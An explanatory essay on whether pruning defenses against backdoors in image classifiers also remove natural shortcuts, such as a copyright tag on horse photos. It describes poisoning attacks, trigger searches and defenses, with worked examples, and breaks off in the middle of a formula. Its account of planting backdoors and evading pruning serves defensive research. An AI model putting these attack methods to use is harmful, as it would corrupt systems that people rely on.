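# What backdoor pruning defenses show about pruning units tied to natural shortcuts

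## Backdoors, shortcuts and pruning: the terms and the question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "car". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn a picture into a label through many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network's labels agree with the labels on thousands of example pictures. Any feature of the pictures that improves this agreement can end up in the weights, even if it has nothing to do with the object the label names.

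An attacker can exploit this by adding a feature to some training pictures and giving those pictures a label of the attacker's choice. Security researchers call the result a backdoor, or trojan. When the pictures contain a telltale feature by accident, the result is similar and is usually called a shortcut. Since 2018, researchers have tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which means switching off the parts of a trained network that respond to the planted feature. There is less direct evidence about pruning accidental shortcuts, so it matters how much of the evidence from backdoors also applies to them.

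### Units and what pruning does to them

A network consists of layers, and each layer contains units. For every picture, each unit produces a number, its activation. To get it, the unit multiplies each activation from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Much of this research uses convolutional networks, whose convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and pruning methods usually switch a whole channel on or off. "Unit" therefore means one neuron in an ordinary layer and one channel in a convolutional layer.

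Suppose a unit receives the activations 0.8, 0 and 2.0 from three units in the layer before, with weights 1.0, 3.0 and 1.5. Its sum, leaving out the bias, is 0.8 + 0 + 3.0 = 3.8. Pruning the unit that sent 2.0 lowers the sum to 0.8. Scaling that unit down to a quarter of its strength instead, which is called soft pruning, gives 1.55. Pruning the unit that sent 0 changes nothing for this picture, but it would lower the sum by 6.0 for a picture on which that unit sends 2.0, because its weight is 3.0. A unit is dormant if its activation stays near zero on all the clean pictures a defender holds. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) built an early backdoor defense on removing dormant units.

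Implementations differ slightly. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, set a pruned unit's incoming weights to zero but keep its bias, so the unit outputs the same value for every picture. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, use soft pruning, which multiplies each activation by a factor between 0 and 1. Both approaches require few decisions because a network has far fewer units than weights. Wu and Wang count 4,810 units and 11 million weights in ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and say this is why a small set of pictures is enough to choose what to prune.

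### A red square and a copyright tag

A training set has 10,000 photographs, half of horses and half of cars. An attacker picks 100 of the car photographs, 1% of the whole set, pastes a small red square (the trigger) in the corner of each, and changes their labels to "horse". Only the square distinguishes these pictures from the other car photographs, so the network learns to associate it with "horse". The trained network handles ordinary photographs about as well as it would have without the attack, but it labels almost any car with a red square as a horse.

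*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced attacks of this kind. In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and the backdoor reduced the sign classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. A poisoning rate of 1% is typical. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, used rates from 0.1% to 10%.

Putting the square on cars and relabelling them is dirty-label poisoning, but anybody who looks through the data may notice a car labelled "horse". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square only to photographs of horses, so every label stays correct. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that this hardly works if the attacker does nothing else. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% attack success. The pictures already match their labels,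 so the model has little need to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues solved this by distorting the pictures slightly before adding the trigger, which made the real content harder to learn from and the trigger more useful by comparison.

The standard example of a natural shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare classifiers. Its makers gathered the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recounts that the horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a watermark on about a fifth of the horse photographs. One classifier trained on the collection relied on it. When the researchers cut the watermark out of a horse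 photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". Many authors name such features after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading the faces of the people asking the questions.

The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older type. Lapuschkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a deep neural network on the same photographs, and its output barely changed when they removed the tag. The deep network used a different shortcut, recognizing aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture. So a model doesn't always learn to depend on a shortcut in its training data. The tag also resembles clean-label poisoning more than dirty-label poisoning, because the tagged horse photographs are correctly labeled. That may partly explain why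 the deep network didn't rely on the tag, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines the core features of a picture as those relevant to the task as its designers intend it, such as the shape of a horse. Core features still predict the label when the setting changes. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on one has taken a shortcut. The survey also separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so even a perfectly fair sample would contain that correlation. The copyright tag is of the second kind, and so is the red square, although its maker introduced it on purpose.

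### Four measurements on one table

A hypothetical classifier has both faults. It learned from the poisoned photographs above, and copyright tags were common on the horse photographs. The table gives invented results for 100 test photographs. None originally contains a red square, and the last two columns show the results after someone pastes a square or a tag onto them.

| True class | Tag in the photograph | Photographs | Correct as they stand | Output "horse" with a red square added | Output "horse" with a tag added |
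|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | yes | 45 | 45 | 45 | (has one already) |
| Horse | no | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Car | yes | 5 | 1 | 5 | (has one already) |
| Car | no | 45 | 44 | 44 | 36 |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary pictures without the trigger. Here it is 45 + 4 + 1 + 44 = 94 out of 100, or 94%, and you can't detect either fault from this figure.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's label. With t for that label and T(x) for picture x with the trigger added, Turner and colleagues write it as

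Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

In the table, 5 + 44 = 49 of the 50 cars are classified as "horse" once they carry a red square, so the rate is 98%. The condition y ≠ t excludes the horses. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has no such condition. Taken literally, it would give a flawless classifier a rate of 50% on these photographs for recognizing the horses. Zero is not always the right target for a defense. Five of the 50 cars are classified as "horse" without the square, so a defense that removed the backdoor completely and changed nothing else would leave a rate of 10%.

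A low attack success rate does not guarantee that the model labels triggered pictures correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that receive their true label. The two figures add up to 100% when there are two classes, but can add up to less when there are more, because a repaired model may stop giving the attacker's label, "horse", and give another wrong one, such as "boat".

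Worst-group accuracy comes from research on shortcuts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort pictures into one group for each combination of class and spurious feature, measure accuracy within each group and report the lowest. The four rows of the table are such groups, with accuracies of 100%, 80%, 20% and 98%, so worst-group accuracy is 20%, for cars with a tag. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also be wide in real experiments. On Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds, an ordinarily trained network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The worst group is usually rare, so its accuracy is often measured on few pictures. In the table it is measured on five cars, and one more correct answer would raise it to 40%.

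An insertion test involves adding the suspected feature to test pictures of every class and measuring how the predictions change. Linhardt and colleagues evaluate their method this way. On the 50 photographs without a tag, the classifier gets 4 of 5 horses and 44 of 45 cars right, or 96% overall. With a tag pasted on, it gets all 5 horses right but only 9 of the 45 cars, or 28% overall. The two sets of pictures differ only in the pasted tag, so the drop must come from the tag or from whatever it happens to cover. It helps to look at the classes separately because accuracy on horses improves. An attack success rate is the result of an insertion test with the trigger, counted only over the classes other than the target. The same count for the tag is the number of cars classified as horses, which rises from 1 of 45 to 36 of 45, or 80%.

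### Who holds what

The backdoor defender in most of this research is a customer. In the scenarios of Gu and colleagues, the customer either pays an outside company to train a network or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out images. Those images contain no trigger, so a backdoored network passes. The customer does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one, and often has no access to the training data. Wu and Wang give their defender 500 clean images. A researcher testing a defense planted the trigger and can compute the attack success rate at every step, but the defender cannot and has to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning.

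People who correct shortcuts usually have more information. They often have the training data, or a similar sample, in which the shortcut still occurs, and many of their methods also require labels marking where it appears. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the Class Artifact Compensation family of methods needs labels showing which pictures in a representative sample contain the feature. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer, uses group labels for a full validation set. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compares it with a method that needs group labels for part of the set and with *NeuronTune* (2025), which needs none. *NeuronTune* looks for suspect units by comparing activations on pictures the model gets right and wrong.

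Group labels help, though perhaps less than one might expect. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without them, by finding the images that break the correlation and rebalancing the training data. The true group labels gave 85.8%. But Kumar's method still needs the training set, and that set must include examples that go against the shortcut.

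Linhardt and colleagues study a case between these two. Their user receives a network from a third party and has up to 700 correctly classified pictures per class, none with the copyright tag. Nobody planted the tag, but this user knows about as little as the backdoor defender does. If the results of backdoor pruning apply to any natural shortcuts, this is a reasonable place to look.

### The argument

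The case for borrowing from backdoor defenses has four premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the others:

1. A trigger is a shortcut.
2. Pruning can remove triggers cheaply, that is, with few clean pictures, little computation and little loss of clean accuracy.
3. Networks store natural shortcuts in the same way as triggers.
4. So pruning can remove natural shortcuts cheaply too.

Versions of this argument have already been published. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats triggers as spurious correlations induced by an attacker, and suggests that methods against backdoors could also work against shortcuts. Wu and Wang's results support Premise 2. With their 500 images, they cut attack success by an average of 96 percentage points over six attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. But the premise has been challenged from the start, since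 Liu and colleagues presented their pruning defense together with an attack designed to survive it.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which gets the least support from the other two premises. Premise 1 concerns the training data and what the model does with a picture, while premise 3 concerns where in the network that happens. Different internal arrangements can produce the same behavior. One network might produce the last column of the table with a single unit that responds only to copyright tags. Another might produce the same column with twenty units that respond to tags and also to manes and legs, which is called entanglement. Pruning would remove the shortcut from the first network with almost no harm to its recognition of horses. In the second, it would remove the ability to recognize horses as well.

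## Is a planted trigger the same kind of thing as a natural shortcut?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest argument for premise 1, that a trigger is a shortcut. Many defenses look for poisoned pictures by assuming that most of the data follows a known pattern and that the small share an adversary supplied will stand out from it. This works if somebody can describe the pattern, but nobody has a usable description of ordinary photographs. Without one, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, a defender has no basis for treating a red square as an anomaly and a hat as normal.

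In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and kept the labels. Networks trained on the altered collection were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is unusual, but the photograph is plausible and its label is correct, so it's hard to see why a defense should flag it. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all. Pasting a small tennis ball into a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

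Some features that can work as triggers are not shortcuts. A hat is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cat, but a tennis ball is a core feature of the class "tennis ball". It also works as a trigger in other pictures, but nobody would want to prune the units that recognize it.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature in a way that covers both hats and red squares. A feature is a function φ, where φ(x) = 1 if picture x contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's support is the set of training pictures that contain it. Its strength is how much the trained model changes when the training data includes one more such picture.

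To make strength precise, imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on pictures with the feature, over models whose training data contained exactly k other pictures with it. The output is a margin, roughly how far the score for the picture's recorded label lies above the scores for other labels. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average margin on red-square pictures is 1.0 for models trained on 20 such pictures and 1.2 for models trained on 21, the strength at 20 is the difference, 0.2.

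To measure this on CIFAR-10, the researchers put a small red square on 1% of the pictures, relabeled those pictures to a single class, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of poisoned pictures in the training half, while the margin on clean pictures did not change.

Nothing in these definitions depends on who put the feature there. That is the sense in which premise 1 is true, and it has an awkward consequence for defenders: every defense must assume something more, either about the data or about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues go through the existing defenses and name the assumption behind each group:

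- Some defenses assume that poisoned and clean pictures form separate clusters in the network's activations. Attackers who know this have built triggers that avoid it.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has some other known form, which a hat need not have.
- A third group assumes that poisoned pictures do nothing to improve accuracy on clean ones. Poisoned pictures with correct labels can break this assumption.
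- Certified defenses, which guarantee their result up to a certain number of poisoned pictures, assume that features common enough to outnumber the attacker's pictures suffice for good accuracy. Many useful features are rarer than that.

Pruning defenses also need an assumption. For *Fine-Pruning* it is that the trigger's units lie dormant on clean pictures.

### Would a natural shortcut be the strongest feature?

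Khaddaj and colleagues make an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. In symbols,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp)

Here p is the number of training pictures with the trigger, φ is any other feature that occurs in exactly p pictures, α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and δ is a positive gap. When the models train on random halves of the data, α is one half.

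A model trained on no poisoned pictures does badly on them because they carry the attacker's label, so the margin g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(p) is high, so the margin must climb steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature with the same support were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

The assumption held in seven of eight test attacks, where estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with a score of at least 97% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned, the score was 60.9%. The networks had so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference, so measured strength fell to about zero even though the backdoor worked very well. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the score to 99.3%.

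This failure matters for natural shortcuts because many of them are common. Every picture in Waterbirds has a background. Once a network has trained on thousands of water backgrounds, one more will hardly change it, so the background would count as weak however heavily the network relies on it. Khaddaj and colleagues give "sky" and "grass" as examples of weak features and a rare dog breed as a strong one, yet grass behind a cow is one of the most familiar examples of a shortcut. The inequality also compares features only at equal support, which leaves open whether a rare trigger is stronger than a common shortcut.

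A natural shortcut also differs from a planted trigger in its starting point. A model that has never trained on a copyright tag can still recognize most horses that carry one, so g(0) is already high and has less room to rise. The strength could still be high. Two of the eight attacks put the trigger on correctly labeled pictures without distorting them, and the trigger still passed the test, with scores of 97.0% and 98.3%. But correct labels did weaken Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a defense that relies on conflict between the trigger and the true label and assumes that poisoned pictures don't help clean accuracy. It restored accuracy on triggered pictures to 86% in a dirty-label test but only 71% in the correctly labeled test with 10% poisoning, where the strength-based method reached 85%.

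A natural shortcut is therefore most likely to meet the assumption if it is fairly rare and makes a large difference where it occurs. The copyright tag might qualify in a network that relies on it, but a background probably would not.

### How few examples are enough

Rare shortcuts matter because networks can learn them from very little data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri added a fixed pattern to a few training pictures of one class and left every label correct. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of 60,000 small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The patterns ranged from a small square in a corner to random noise over the whole picture.

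They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of the marked class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, the share of pictures with such a rise was significantly higher with three marked examples than with none, for all three datasets and both classes they tried. In some cases a single marked example was enough. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the CIFAR-10 models, so an ordinary test would not reveal the problem.

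This seems to contradict Turner and colleagues, who found that correctly labeled poisoning hardly works without distorted pictures, but the two studies measured different things. Turner and colleagues counted pictures whose label changed to the attacker's, while Yang and colleagues counted increases in probability, which often leave the final label unchanged. When Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on test pictures with the pattern added, it began to fall further only at around 10 to 100 marked examples. The strongest noise pattern also lowered accuracy in networks that had never trained on it, so part of the drop comes from covering the picture with noise.

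The researchers also tested natural features, using NICO++, a collection of photographs labeled by object and context, such as autumn, grass or water. They removed every photograph with a given context from the training data, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. For example, the only autumn photographs in the training data might show aeroplanes. At test time they counted how many other objects in autumn scenes the network labeled as aeroplanes. Ten such photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

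Natural features can behave like triggers at very low frequencies, but less reliably than a pasted pattern. A simple linear model that Yang and colleagues analyzed may explain why. In the model, the effect of a spurious pattern jumps as soon as a few examples contain it, provided that the pattern is large compared with the random variation along the same direction. A pasted pattern easily meets this condition because it is identical every time, while a natural feature such as autumn looks different in every photograph. If this explanation is right, a copyright tag with fixed wording should be easier to learn from a few examples than a type of background.

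### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Another way to compare planted triggers with natural shortcuts is to search for triggers in models trained on clean data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* for 56 models: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyze software. They call a trigger found this way a natural backdoor. It is a fixed change to the input that doesn't affect how a person would judge it but makes the model give most inputs a chosen wrong label.

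For a patch, the search looks for a mask m and a pattern δ, and replaces each picture x with

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

The original pixel stays where the mask m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. An optimization algorithm adjusts the mask and the pattern so that as many clean pictures as possible receive the target label, with a penalty for large masks. Other versions search for color filters, faint overlays and texture changes.

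The searches found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. One patch covering 0.9% of the picture made an ImageNet classifier give the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 validation pictures. Three existing scanners, built to detect planted triggers, found 24, 53 and 65. They found fewer partly because of what they were designed to detect. Everything they found was a patch, while the 315 include filters and other changes to the whole picture. The criterion for a valid backdoor was also generous in places. One type succeeded almost every time, as expected when half the picture is replaced with part of another.

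A bigger question is whether these patterns are shortcuts, since an optimization algorithm can produce a pattern that occurs in no training picture. Tao and colleagues trace the patterns mainly to the training data, because patterns they built to fool three CIFAR-10 networks also fooled five others with different architectures, mostly at rates above 70%. That suggests the networks learned some of the same features from the data, but it doesn't show that those features were spurious, since networks trained on the same pictures also learn the same core features.

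### Distinguishing planted from natural triggers

People who scan models for backdoors found early on that natural triggers cause false alarms. These were especially troublesome in TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that included a public competition to identify attacked models. In the competition's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

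Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, built a method to tell them apart by looking at units. Suppose a scanner has found a pattern that turns pictures of class V into class T. EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of units in one layer that separates the two classes. Copying these units' activations from a T picture into a V picture must change the answer to T, and copying them the other way must change it to V. It then repeats the search with ordinary V pictures and V pictures that carry the pattern. This gives two masks, M₁ for the difference between the classes and M₂ for the effect of the pattern, with a value between 0 and 1 for each unit. The pattern counts as natural if

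sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The overlap must exceed a fraction β of the smaller mask. A further check classifies the pattern as natural if each mask can replace the other.

In one test on second-round models, the scanner alone wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean models. Adding EX-RAY reduced this to 19, but also reduced correct detections from 254 to 198 of the 276 attacked models. Across all the main tests, EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of false alarms and lost up to 30% of correct detections. It also misclassified one planted trigger, a red polygon, as natural because the two classes differed mainly in having red or white borders.

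These results are useful for the pruning question because the masks are lists of units. In most of the attacked models, the planted trigger worked largely through units that the network did not need for separating the two classes. In most of the clean models that caused false alarms, the pattern worked through the same units that separated the classes, so pruning them would damage the classifier.

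But many of those natural triggers were core features in the wrong place. One was a patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, which made the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. A copyright tag is not a core feature. If the clean horse and car pictures carry no tags, the units that separate them may have little to do with tags, and EX-RAY could well report the tag as planted. That would be encouraging for someone who wants to prune the units tied to the tag. Pruning depends on whether the classes also need the units tied to a feature, and the feature's origin is only a rough guide to that.

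### How defenses against planted triggers fare on natural ones

Tao and colleagues applied *Fine-Pruning* to 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 2%. Patches worked as well on the pruned networks as on the originals. Triggers that change color, texture or other features across the whole picture worked slightly less well, with a larger drop in only one network. The researchers report similar results for Wu and Wang's pruning method and a third defense, but give no figures.

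Tao and colleagues searched each pruned network for new triggers, which is a stricter test than the usual one of measuring attack success with the original trigger. Their result means that some pattern still fools a pruned network. Someone removing a known shortcut wants to know whether a particular feature the network relied on before pruning has lost its effect. The result doesn't show this, so it is weaker evidence against pruning shortcuts than it first seems.

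Other defenses also did poorly. STRIP overlays a suspicious picture with other pictures and checks whether the predicted label stays unusually stable, as it tends to with a planted trigger. It kept the share of missed triggers below 20% for only 3 of 20 ImageNet models against patches that work on every class, for one model against patches aimed at one class, and for none against the whole-picture triggers. PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the picture in turn and looks for a consistent prediction, could guarantee the correct label for close to 0% of the triggered pictures.

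Retraining worked better. Tao and colleagues generated new patches during training and taught a network to ignore them. The success rate of patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The same retraining was less effective against some other natural triggers. The success rate of filters fell only from 47.6% to 35.9%, and triggers made from half of another picture still worked every time.

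Liu and colleagues compared planted and natural triggers directly, but on only five CIFAR-10 models of each kind. They retrained each model to ignore the trigger a scanner had found, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work again, where a larger size means a better repair. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. Accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point in the attacked models and by 2.8 in the clean ones. With so few models this is weak evidence, but like the overlap between masks, it suggests that natural triggers are harder to remove without harming the task.

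In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for variable and function names that change the output of models that read computer code, then tested defenses with the triggers they found. When the task was to decide whether a piece of code contained a security flaw, planted triggers succeeded almost every time, while natural triggers had average success rates of 38%, 6% and 68% in three models.

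Most defenses were unreliable even by this more forgiving test. Removing suspicious clusters from the training data lowered the success rate in the first model from 37.7% to 23.6%, but nearly doubled it in the second, from 6.4% to 11.9%. A defense applied during training raised the first model's rate to 47.1%. Only unlearning, which retrains the model on examples that contain the trigger without the target label, worked consistently, lowering the average rate to about 3%. However, unlearning can only remove triggers that someone has already found. Chen and colleagues did not test any pruning defenses.

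In the last layer of one model, a planted trigger shifted the internal activations by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for a natural trigger. Inputs with the planted trigger formed clear clusters in the deeper layers, while inputs with the natural trigger stayed mixed with clean ones. A defense that looks for unusual activations therefore has less evidence for detecting a natural trigger. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the planted trigger was also more effective, and a weaker trigger might be expected to shift the activations less.

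The code study gives better evidence than the image studies that natural triggers contain real shortcuts. In a task of finding code that matches a description, one trigger included the word "filename", which was unusually common in code matching the target word "file". Removing "filename" weakened the trigger, and the average position of the manipulated code fell from 31% to 41% of the way down the search results. Removing other words made little difference. However, the words most strongly tied to the target worked much less well alone than the full trigger did. Natural triggers seem to combine a shortcut with additions that make it more effective, so removing the shortcut might only weaken the trigger.

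### Proposals to reuse backdoor defenses

Several groups nonetheless think planted triggers and natural shortcuts are similar enough that work on one could help with the other. TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes "natural trojans" as vulnerabilities that models develop by learning incorrect shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers may be able to exploit these like planted triggers, and Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the program's methods can help find and fix them. But they say that removing even planted trojans completely, without harming normal performance, is still an unsolved problem.

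Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that detecting backdoors may be equivalent to finding features already present in the data, in which case a backdoor detector could also be used to find shortcuts. Tao and colleagues propose adding their retraining method to normal training. Chen and colleagues suggest that reducing bias in the training data could also reduce natural backdoors. These proposals mostly concern finding features or retraining models, so they give little direct support to pruning.

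### Differences that matter for pruning

Planted triggers and natural shortcuts can both be called features, but they differ in ways that could decide whether pruning works. The table compares a typical planted trigger with natural shortcuts, and its last column gives the likely consequence for pruning.

| Property | Planted trigger | Natural shortcut | Likely consequence for pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
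| How often it occurs | The attacker chooses, often around 1% of the training data | Anything from a handful of pictures to nearly all of a class | Units for a common feature are active on ordinary pictures, so they don't look dormant |
| Relation to the true label | Conflicts with it in dirty-label poisoning; accompanies it in clean-label poisoning | Usually accompanies it | Without conflict, the network has less reason to keep the feature apart from core features |
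| How simple it is | Often one fixed pattern, though some attacks vary it | A tag is simple; a background varies from picture to picture | A varied feature may involve more units |
| Whether data free of it exist | Yes, any ordinary pictures from another source | Yes for a tag; hard to find for a background that nearly always accompanies the class | Some methods need clean pictures to choose units or to check accuracy |
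| Whether one can add and remove it at will | Yes, the researcher has the exact trigger | Easy for a tag; harder for a background; very hard for a property such as age | Without a clean insertion test, it's hard to measure whether pruning worked |

Even clean-label poisoning, the closest match to a natural shortcut, uses a pattern that someone can add exactly. An attacker can also use a trigger very unlike the typical one, such as a color filter or a slight warping of the whole picture, which may be less simple than a copyright tag.

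Natural shortcuts differ in how closely they resemble planted triggers. The copyright tag is much like one, since it is fairly uncommon, has a simple form, is absent from many easily found pictures, and can be pasted on or cut out by anyone. It differs from the trigger in a usual dirty-label attack only in that it agrees with the true label. The water behind a waterbird is common, varied and hard to separate from the bird's usual surroundings. Evidence from planted triggers is therefore a better guide to tags, borders and other marks left by data collection than to backgrounds. Even for tags, we don't yet know whether the network stores them in separate units.

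## How pruning defenses choose the units to remove

A backdoor defender doesn't know which units the trigger acts through. Every pruning defense therefore computes a number for each unit and treats an extreme value as a sign that the trigger acts through it. The choice of number always involves an assumption about how trigger units differ from other units. Anyone who uses the same number to find the units behind a natural shortcut assumes that those units differ in the same way.

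### Dormancy on clean pictures

The oldest criterion comes from *Fine-Pruning*. Liu and colleagues compared average activations on clean and triggered inputs, and found units in the last convolutional layer that responded to the trigger but were inactive on clean inputs. They inferred that the backdoor was using some of the network's spare capacity. If so, a defender can remove the backdoor by pruning the units that clean inputs don't activate.

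The defender runs n clean pictures through the network and records each unit's mean activation:

ā_k = (1/n) · Σ a_k(xᵢ)

Here a_k(xᵢ) is the activation of unit k on picture xᵢ. The defender prunes the unit with the lowest mean, then the next lowest, and so on, checking clean accuracy after each step. The defender stops when accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features sparsely and pruning a unit there changes the network's behavior more. The method needs some clean pictures and enough computing power to run the network, but no training.

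Suppose the last convolutional layer of the horse-and-car classifier has five units. The classifier multiplies each unit's activation by the weight in the last column and adds up the results. A positive total means "horse" and a negative total means "car".

| Unit | Responds to | Clean horse | Clean car | Car with red square | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | Red square | 0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1 |
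| C | Wheels | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| D | Legs, and to some extent the red square | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| E | Windows | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **1.2** | **−2.9** | **1.3** | |

The classifier gets clean pictures right and calls a car with a red square a horse. If half the defender's clean pictures show horses and half show cars, the mean activations are 0 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.6 for C, 1.2 for D and 1.5 for E, so the defender prunes in alphabetical order. Removing A changes nothing. Removing B lowers the total for the car with the square from 1.3 to −1.8, so the classifier calls it a car again, and hardly affects the clean pictures. Removing C raises the clean car's total from −3.0 to −2.0, so the classifier may now mislabel less typical cars. Removing D lowers the clean horse's total to −0.6, so the classifier calls it a car, and a sensible defender stops before this step.

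Liu and colleagues saw roughly the same three phases in real networks. The first units pruned were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, and removing them had no effect. The next units were active only on triggered inputs, so removing them reduced attack success while clean accuracy held. Pruning then removed units necessary for the clean task, and clean accuracy began to drop.

They tested the rule on three attacks and stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%:

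- In a face recognition network, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify anyone as one chosen person. Pruning cut attack success from 99% to 0%.
- In a network that recognizes spoken digits, a noise pattern made it report the next digit up. Success fell from 77% to 13%.
- In a traffic sign network, a Post-it note made it misread the sign. Success fell from 98% to 35%.

The traffic sign figure measures something different from the other two. That attack had no target label, so Liu and colleagues measured success as the relative loss of accuracy, which is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. A remaining success of 35% means that the pruned network recognized signs with a note about 65% as often as signs without one.

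The backdoors failed only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the units in the layer, partly because low activation doesn't distinguish a trigger unit from an idle one. The defender therefore has to remove idle units like A before reaching B. These networks had so many idle units that removing them did little harm. The ranking also fails if the trigger acts mainly through a unit like D. Liu and colleagues built an attack that makes this happen, so their full defense adds fine-tuning after pruning.

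### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Wu and Wang found a way to tell idle units from trigger units without having the trigger. In Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the defender makes small changes to the network's own weights and looks for the changes that do the most harm. A unit's output becomes

φ( (1 + δ)·w·h + (1 + ξ)·b )

where h stands for the activations from the previous layer, w for the unit's weights and b for its bias. The numbers δ and ξ can be positive or negative, but neither may exceed a limit ε in size. An optimization algorithm chooses them for all units at once so as to raise the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, on clean pictures.

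When Wu and Wang changed the weights of one clean and two backdoored networks this way, the backdoored ones made more mistakes at the same ε. In most of those mistakes, the network output the attacker's label. None of the pictures contained a trigger, so the weight changes themselves had activated the backdoor.

Suppose that on a clean picture a trigger unit's weighted inputs add up to 2.0 and its bias is −2.1. The sum is −0.1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the unit looks dormant. With ε = 0.4, the algorithm can raise the weighted inputs to 2.8 and shrink the bias to −1.26. The unit then outputs 1.54 and pushes the prediction toward the attacker's label. A dormant unit unrelated to the trigger can be activated in the same way, but this does little harm if later layers give its output little weight.

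To decide what to prune, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solve

min over m of [ α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b) ]

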